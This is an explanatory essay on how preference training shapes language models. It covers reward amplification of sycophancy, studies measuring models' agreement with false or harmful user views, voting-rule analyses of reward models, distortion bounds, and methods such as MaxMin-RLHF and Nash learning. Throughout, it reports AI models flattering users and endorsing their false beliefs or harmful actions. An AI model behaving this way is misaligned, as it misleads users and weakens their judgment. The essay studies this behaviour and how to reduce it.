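A simple example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.2 points lower than a correction, while user ratings score it 0.4 points higher. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the combined gap in favour of agreement is

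0.4w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.6w − 0.2

Once w passes one third, the combined reward favours agreement, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Testing whether users like a model will not reveal sycophancy if users like being agreed with.

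This is a developer's account of its own product, so it is valuable but incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown.

### How a 60–40 preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases a behaviour. They started from the closed-form policy, which multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(β × r) and rescales. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

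change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β × r), and both the covariance and the average are over the base model's answers. The covariance is positive when answers that show the behaviour get larger multipliers, on average, than answers that don't. The behaviour becomes more common in exactly those cases. Nothing in the formula is specific to sycophancy, so it applies equally to hedging or bullet points.

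For sycophancy, take a prompt in which the user believes something false. Let p be the base model's chance of agreeing, m₁ the average of exp(β × r) over agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over correcting answers. The result can then be written in terms of odds:

new odds of agreeing = p / (1 − p) × m₁ / m₀

Suppose annotators prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones 60% of the time, close to the 59% in two of the datasets above. As with the moon-landing answers, the reward gap is ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, m₁ / m₀ is exp(0.405β), or 1.5 to the power β, which is about 7.6 at β = 5. A base model that agrees 20% of the time has odds of agreeing of 0.25. Training raises these odds to about 1.9, so the trained policy agrees about 65.5% of the time.

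| Tilt strength β | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 36.8% |

The increase in agreement depends heavily on the starting rate. If the base model almost never accepts a false claim, optimisation raises agreement only slightly, at least until β is high. The increase also depends on the size of the preference. With the 52.5% figure from Community Alignment, agreement would rise from 20% to only about 29% at β = 5.

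The example unrealistically gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another. When scores vary within each group, the highest ones count for more as β rises, because the multiplier is exponential. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 5. The average correction scores only 0.5, so weak optimisation (β = 0.1) raises agreement from 20% to 20.6%. At β = 1, the excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to about 4%. Similarly, a few unusually appealing sycophantic answers could make strong optimisation favour agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

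### Why a majority of agreeable choices is not enough

When β is small, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The last term is the mean reward gap, and under weak optimisation its sign determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. In the 60–40 example, the approximation gives a rise of 6.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact 7.3. At β = 5, it gives 32 points, but the exact rise is about 45.

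Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to annotators through mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If P is the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair, the bias statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, B equals the mean reward gap exactly.

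It might seem that agreeing answers would get the higher average reward whenever annotators chose them more than half the time. But B averages log-odds, and a few overwhelming defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 85% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 15% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win about 51% of comparisons overall, yet

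B = 0.85 × 0.405 + 0.15 × (−4.595) ≈ −0.34

Corrections therefore earn a higher average reward. Very weak optimisation (β = 0.1) reduces sycophancy, but only from 20% to 19.7%. At β = 5, the policy has dropped the fawning answers and kept the agreeable ones that annotators liked, and sycophancy rises to about 62%. A negative B therefore does not guarantee safety when a developer optimises hard.

Real choices also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap is still positive if B is greater than ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the threshold is about 0.22, so B = 0.405 is large enough. With an error of 4 points, the threshold rises to 0.44, and the theorem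 no longer guarantees a positive gap for that value of B.

B measures a preference for the user's view, whatever that view is. It can be positive for users on both sides of a political dispute, so a dataset that balances left-wing and right-wing opinions could still teach a model to agree with everyone.

Annotators might favour the user's view out of politeness, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the effect should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Users do both when they give GPT-4o thumbs ratings or vote on Chatbot Arena. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena had the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, but this is suggestive at best because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

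### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. Each prompt included pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or an "Are you sure?" challenge. A language model answered each prompt 64 times with instructions to support the user and 64 times with instructions to be accurate and correct mistakes. Public reward models then scored all 128 answers.

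Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, optimisation ought to make a model less sycophantic. The figures were similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average score and applied best-of-N to a different instruction-tuned model. As predicted, the selected answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The same model also became more sycophantic after PPO training.

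Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N answers regardless of the margin, so even a tiny gap in scores can matter. If the model agrees with the user 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, best-of-N picks a correction only when all N answers are corrections. The chance of agreement is then 1 − 0.8^N, or 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. These figures are the same whether annotators preferred agreement 60–40 or 51–49.

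These experiments are better evidence that rewards affect a model's behaviour than that annotators' preferences affect the rewards. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test mainly shows that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers. The instructions may also have changed the answers' tone, and the reward models may have been responding to encouragement or confidence as well as agreement. A few prompts contained no false belief, including one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

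The theory helps explain some confusing earlier results. When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased: giving in to a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating such mistakes increased, as did praising work because the user liked it. If the direction of change depends on the prompts, the base model's answers and the strength of optimisation, different kinds of sycophancy need not rise or fall together.

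Bhattacharjee and colleagues watched a bias grow during training, although with an AI judge in place of human annotators. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a grading rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew steadily:

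| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

All 20 pairs moved in the same direction by the end, but the effect was far smaller than in the worked example. The researchers had also searched for values that would cause the problem, and with 20 values chosen at random, some gaps went the other way.

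### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward is too high for agreeing answers, a developer can subtract a fixed amount, λ, whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from rising above the base model's rate is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if optimisation would not increase sycophancy anyway. In the worked example, m₁ / m₀ is 1.5^5, so λ is ln(1.5), or 0.405. This exactly cancels the reward gap, and the policy goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. It doesn't go lower, because the penalty only stops optimisation from adding sycophancy and leaves whatever was there before.

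The correction changes the ordinary RLHF policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while making it no more sycophantic than the base model. It lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so the relative probabilities among agreeing answers stay the same, as do those among answers that correct the user. Within each group, the policy therefore keeps whatever else it learned from the reward about tone or clarity.

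Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty controls only the average, so sycophancy could still rise on some prompts if it fell enough on others.

The method needs a reliable detector of agreement. Suppose a detector misses 20% of the agreeing answers in the worked example, perhaps because they support the user's view through selective framing without saying so. Those answers avoid the penalty, and their weight still grows 7.6-fold. Training then raises total agreement from 20% to about 37%, and the share of it that the detector misses rises from 20% to roughly two thirds.

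The detector also has to distinguish users' false beliefs from true ones. The attempt described in the previous section to remove the preference for agreement from reward models also lowered scores for agreeing with users who were right. Penalising agreement only when the user's belief is false avoids this, but a developer who could identify every false belief in the training prompts would already have solved much of the problem of rewarding truth.

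Shapira and colleagues proved these results but did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal from the reward, so a penalty can probably work. It is not yet known whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

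Finished models agree with users far more often than people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared 11 models' responses to requests for advice with people's. Among responses that took a clear position, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rates averaged 48 percentage points higher. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

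The models also endorsed the user's actions in 51% of Reddit forum cases in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. They did the same for 47% of statements describing harmful actions, including deceit and forgery.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. A developer who trained on these participants' ratings would therefore reward answers that made them less willing to repair their relationships.

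That makes preference training a plausible cause, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. But comparing finished models with people can't show that preference training is the cause, because pretraining or demonstrations could also have made the models agreeable. The people in the comparison also differ from assistants, because strangers on Reddit have little reason to be supportive.

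When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

To separate the training stages, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each one. They measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, adopted the user's opinions, and gave overly validating advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These were the scores after training on demonstrations and then on preferences:

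| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Adopting the user's opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Overly validating advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Much of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On the advice test, the pretrained models scored 41% to 53%, and training on demonstrations raised this to 75% to 84%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should address sycophancy when they choose data for the earlier stages, since fixing the preference data alone would leave most of it in place.

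Percentages can understate the effect of preference training on models that were already highly sycophantic. Tülu's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on the opinion test doubled its odds of adopting the user's opinion, from about 5.6 to 11.5. The amplification formula works in odds, so a modest percentage rise near the top of the scale can reflect a substantial effect from the training signal.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also examined OLMo, which had become more sycophantic on all three tests, and found that sycophancy emerged when the model was trained with DPO. Training on only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so much of the effect came from contrasting them with rejected ones. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. The study attributes the increase to a teacher model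 whose sycophancy carried over through neutral data, which means preference training can make a model more agreeable even when no annotator has rewarded agreement.

These studies are evidence against human preferences being the main source of sycophancy in current open models. They are weaker evidence about RLHF on human choices, which the worked example describes. All three models in Yang and colleagues' study learned directly from preference pairs, without optimising against a separate reward model, and an AI judge supplied Tülu's new comparisons. A closer test would start from one instruction-tuned model, train a reward model on human comparisons, and measure sycophancy at several values of β.

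## What a single reward does with people who disagree

In many comparisons, people disagree and nobody is mistaken, whereas sycophancy is a fault because the user's belief is false or unsound. For example, one person wants a short explanation of the moon landing and another wants a detailed one. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training on it settles such disagreements one way or another. This would happen even with honest annotators, unlimited comparisons and no inherited bias.

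### Noise and disagreement

Annotators' choices can conflict because some of them make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators choose an answer because they miss an arithmetic error in it. All 100 would choose the other answer if they checked the sum, so the conflict is noise. But if both answers are correct, and 60 annotators prefer the short one while 40 prefer the long one, they will still disagree after checking.

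The Bradley–Terry model fits the same rewards to both sets of choices, so strong optimisation makes the majority's answer almost certain in either case. A developer wants this result when the minority has overlooked an error, but when tastes differ, it means that 40% of people nearly always get the answer they like less.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity or a momentary lapse of attention. They prove that, despite hidden context, the fitted scores still rank answers by their average benefit if people's valuations differ only by random errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting this condition, but differences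 in taste usually don't, because a person who likes brevity will value every short answer more and every long answer less.

According to Halpern and colleagues, treating all conflict as noise has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

### Why fitted scores follow the Borda rule

When people disagree, the Bradley–Terry model combines their choices in the same way as an eighteenth-century voting rule. We can show this for a few candidate answers to one prompt, assuming that people compare every pair equally often, comparisons are unlimited, and each answer's score can take any value. P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z.

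1. Raising y's score r(y) slightly changes the loss on the pair y and z at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). This is the predicted win rate minus the actual one, like the slope σ(d) − 0.6 in the moon-landing example.
2. At the lowest loss, these slopes add up to zero over all of y's opponents. So y's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. Now count each answer as tying with itself, which doesn't change the order of the Borda scores. An answer with score t then has an average predicted win rate of f(t), the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all the candidates z. The same function f applies to every answer, and it rises with t.
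4. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

The equality in the second step goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929, according to Halpern and colleagues.

Real reward models can do worse than the Borda rule. The proof assumes each answer's score can be set independently, but in a neural network, changing one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a reward model built on fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. In an extreme case, a reward model might measure only length. Suppose everyone prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word one, but everyone also prefers the 100-word answer to a version padded to 110 words. The fitted model will favour longer answers, because the comparisons with the 300-word answer involve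 much larger differences in length, and it will therefore score the padded version above the 100-word answer.

### How a third answer changes the winner

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The win rates are:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
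| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these win rates puts B's reward about 0.305 above A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% would. If the base model gave A and B equal probability, optimisation at β = 10 would make B about 21 times as likely as A.

If C is removed, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and C was nobody's favourite. B had won only because it beats C more reliably than A does.

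B's victory is defensible because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. The Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers, which may suit an assistant that serves millions of people. Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% who want A could falsely claim to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them did, B's score would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people who rate a product they use might try it.

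### Near-duplicates and majority labels

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with, and in preference training the language model writes those answers. Language models often write the same answer many times with slightly different wording. Suppose the candidates are four versions of A that people like equally, along with B and C. Each version of A beats the other three half the time, so its score falls to (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.54. B is now compared with four versions of A and beats each only 40% of the time, so its score falls further, to (4 × 0.4 + 1) / 5 = 0.52, and A, which lost before the paraphrases were added, now wins.

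Halpern and colleagues describe a correction developed by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. The method represents answers as points in a space and weights each one by the share of the space closest to it. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If the four versions of A share the weight that one would have had, B wins again. Under some technical conditions, adding a near-copy barely changes the scores. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness, because two answers that differ only by the word "not" have similar wording but opposite meanings.

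The way developers process labels can also change the winner. Many projects collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the example, A then beats both B and C, and B beats only C. Fitting scores to these labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), so A wins instead of B. Keeping only the majority's choice discards the fact that 40% of people put A last, though it may also reduce noise. Most of InstructGPT's training comparisons had a single label, so the dataset as a whole could still reflect splits in opinion.

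### How strongly people care

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60% of people gain 0.1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 0.9 from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B.

Whether the comparisons reveal this depends on choice sharpness, written s, which measures how reliably a person picks the option they value more. Someone who values two answers at u(y) and u(z) picks y with probability σ(s × (u(y) − u(z))). The overall share of choices that go to A is therefore

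0.6 × σ(0.1s) + 0.4 × σ(−0.9s)

At s = 5, A gets about 38% of the choices and B wins, because people who slightly prefer A often choose B by chance, while those who strongly prefer B almost never choose A. At s = 50, nearly everyone chooses the answer they value more, so A gets about 60% of the choices and wins, even though its average benefit is one sixth of B's. The winner changes at about s = 16.

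More reliable annotators can thus lower the average benefit of the result. People make more mistakes when they care less, so annotators who make fewer mistakes reveal less about how much they care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, an assistant that helps students apply to college in the US. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most users but could seriously harm the few who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always rank options by their average benefit using comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also warn that simply catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

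### How much average benefit can be lost

Distortion measures the loss in the example as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit a method delivers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) brought this idea from voting theory to preference training. The paper puts each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that everyone chooses with the same sharpness s (β in the paper). With s = 50, the population above gives a ratio of 6.

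Some loss is unavoidable when each person supplies one comparison. Suppose s = 4.6, and 18.7% of people gain 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The other 81.3% gain nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority chooses the special answer over a rival 99% of the time, and the majority chooses the rival about 61% of the time. These tendencies cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 in the data. The special answer has an average benefit of 0.187, about 2.3 times the 0.081 of each other answer, but the data don't show which answer is special. If there are many answers, a guess will almost certainly pick one of the worse ones.

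Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. For RLHF without a KL penalty, which ends up choosing the answer with the highest Borda score, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number. When s is large, it is also at least about s, or twice the unavoidable loss.

| Choice sharpness s | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
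|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 |

At s = 4.6, a person would pick a worthless answer over an ideal one about 1% of the time. Gölz and colleagues consider a distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

Their most alarming result concerns RLHF that has to stay close to the base model. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with s. The following example, based on their proof, shows how this could happen at s = 10:

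- Almost everyone values answer Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0.
- Two people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and the other answers at 0.
- Nearly all comparisons involve Z, but the base model almost never writes Z, so the policy effectively has to choose between X and Y.

X and Y both lose to Z almost every time, but Y's few admirers give it about 2.5 wins in every 10,000 comparisons with Z, while X gets about 2.2. People would choose X over Y 73% of the time, but if that comparison is rare enough, it hardly affects the scores. Y therefore scores slightly higher, and strong optimisation moves nearly all the probability to it. The average benefit is then 0.0002, 500 times smaller than the 0.1 that choosing X would have given. DPO has the same weakness in this analysis. If the answers in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed s.

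### The reply from Oko and colleagues

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the base model writes, and is not a basic property of RLHF. In the example, people mostly judged answers against Z, which the model could hardly ever produce.

Their analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme scores before training the policy. Clipping would help in the example. X and Y both score more than 8 points below Z, so limiting scores to at most 5 points below the highest would make X and Y equal. Training would then no longer favor Y over X, and if the base model wrote each of them half the time, the policy would keep half of the achievable benefit.

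Oko and colleagues find that in a representative case, distortion grows roughly as s × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the base model's output. Because of the logarithm, even large mismatches have a moderate effect. B is about 4.6 if the two frequencies differ by at most a factor of 100, and about 13.8 if they differ by at most a factor of a million. If the two distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because its users are diverse.

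The reply answers a question that Gölz and colleagues left open, and it makes the exponential worst case seem avoidable. But it doesn't remove the loss that affects every method, and an extreme mismatch can still cause a large loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also point out that the result for matching distributions assumes unlimited comparisons, each between two answers drawn independently from the base model.

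Two attempts to speed up learning don't meet those conditions. Google DeepMind's label-saving method picks the two answers in a pair together because its predictions about them conflict, and ActiveUltraFeedback draws answers from 30 different models. A developer who uses selected pairs therefore can't rely on the reassuring result for protection. This doesn't show that either method serves its users badly, since the theorems describe worst cases.

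### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that reports how much people's valuations of an answer vary. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a whole distribution of scores for each answer. In its simpler version, each answer has a mean m and a variance v, and the chance that y beats z is

Φ((m(y) − m(z)) / √(v(y) + v(z)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that people value very differently should get a high variance, and the variance should stay high however much data there is.

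The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the more harmless one in the other, but the reward model had no information about which instruction applied. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two instructions without labels.

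They also tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each jailbreak came with a safe answer and an unsafe one. The cautious version in the last row scores an answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution, so it penalises answers that look bad by either standard.

| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
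|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with a single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score nearly halved the error rate on jailbreaks and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. But the conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, and Anthropic clearly wanted harmlessness to take priority on these prompts. When people themselves disagree, the same caution effectively gives a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. It would penalize an answer that most people love and a few hate, whether or not the few had a good reason.

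### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward fits a group less well when its preferences are more distinctive and its share of the data is smaller. They aim to make the policy as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

They demonstrated the problem with two simulated groups of users, played by GPT-4, whose preferences differed. As one group came to dominate the data, a single reward model became worse than guessing at predicting the other group's choices:

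| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF starts with a reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiment, this sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. The method then trains the policy in steps, each raising the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

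With the same two groups, the MaxMin-RLHF policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0% judged by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward from 10:1 data won 55.1% and 45.1%. The fairest comparison is with a policy whose single reward was trained on equal numbers of each group, because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from an even mix. That policy won 56.0% and 52.0%. The minority also gained in two other pairs of groups, but only by two or three points, which could easily be chance with 50 test prompts.

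The results also depend on whether one answer can satisfy both groups, which is impossible if one group wants long answers and the other wants short ones. A smaller experiment used compatible preferences, with 80% of the simulated users wanting positive film reviews and 20% wanting short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both short and positive.

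The method also requires the developer to fix the number of groups in advance and collect several comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person is not enough, because a 50–50 split could mean either that everyone is indifferent or that people have strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. The time people take to choose can also show how strongly they feel.

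Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing rewards between groups. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores within a group. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit the data equally well, but the group would then look well off and training would not prioritize it. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale, because the preference data doesn't provide one.

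### Nash learning

Nash learning avoids scores altogether. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

Here P is the chance that a random person prefers π's answer to π′'s. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. A KL penalty on both policies makes the solution unique. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced the approach and tested it on text summarisation.

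In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning without a KL penalty always chooses A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. Removing C doesn't change the result, and neither does adding exact copies of an answer, although adding near-copies can.

Dropping scores also helps when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a model based on scores can't represent such a cycle. Here it gives all three answers the same score, so the policy keeps the base model's proportions. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the probability.

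Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, whatever the base model and however the pairs are chosen. The proof works because the learned policy must win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average benefit.

Even with an optimal worst case, Nash learning can still give some populations a poor result. With two answers and no KL penalty, it picks whichever one gets more than half of the choices. In the example of strong and weak preferences, it picks A at s = 50 and loses the same factor of 6 as RLHF. When one answer beats every other, the minority gets nothing from the lottery. Training is also more complicated, because the policy has to improve against opponents that change as it learns.

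### Three rival standards

These methods serve different moral aims. The example in which 60% of people gain 0.1 from A and 40% gain 0.9 from B shows how far apart the aims can be, even if a developer knows everyone's benefits exactly:

| Standard | Best policy | Benefit to each of the 60% | Benefit to each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average benefit | Always B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
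| Majority rule | Always A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Best for the worst-off group | A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Maximising average benefit accounts for how much people care, but it can leave most of them with nothing, and it requires a way to compare one person's benefit with another's. Majority rule needs no such comparison and is easy to justify to the public, but it lets a mild preference override an urgent need. Favouring the worst-off group protects minorities, but here it cuts the average benefit to a quarter of its maximum so that the 60% can gain 0.09 each.

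More data or a better optimiser can bring a policy closer to any one of these standards, but can't show which standard is right. A developer who minimises the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has still chosen a rule for settling disagreements, roughly the Borda rule, usually without defending it. The theorems on distortion don't show which standard is right either, because they take average benefit as the goal, and Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average benefit necessary but not sufficient.

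On factual questions, all three standards can be wrong, because a false belief about the moon landing is not an interest that the answer should balance against other people's interests. It is then reasonable to treat conflicts as noise. But many prompts mix facts with values, and a single comparison doesn't show whether people disagreed about the facts or the values.

### Different answers for different groups

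Some of these conflicts arise only because everyone gets the same policy. If the assistant could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, the average benefit would be 0.42, higher than under any of the three standards, and nobody would lose. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that does this for groups named in advance, including overlapping ones. It is designed to serve each group about as well as the best single policy for that group.

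Researchers tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and expertise, they divided the largest benefit a single policy could have given the group by the benefit it received, so a lower ratio is better. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when coffees were picked at random. Nash learning raised the average benefit across the population but left several groups worse off than they would have been with no training.

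The result was different for six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing 16 kinds of reader. The worst-group ratio was 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, and hardly any of the simulated readers liked them best, so training one policy for everyone helped every kind of reader avoid them. Pooling people's choices seems to work well for removing errors but less well for matters of taste. The researchers picked the groups partly because their preferences differed, and neither test involved training a language model.

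Serving groups separately requires the developer to know which groups a user belongs to. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to each person could narrow the information that person sees and reinforce what they already believe.

Learning each group's preferences also takes more data than learning one reward for everyone. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group makes up 5% of users, reaching a given accuracy for it takes about 20 times as many total comparisons as reaching the same accuracy for the whole population. Preference training needs relatively little data partly because it pools everyone's choices into one reward, but much of the resulting error falls on small groups with unusual preferences.

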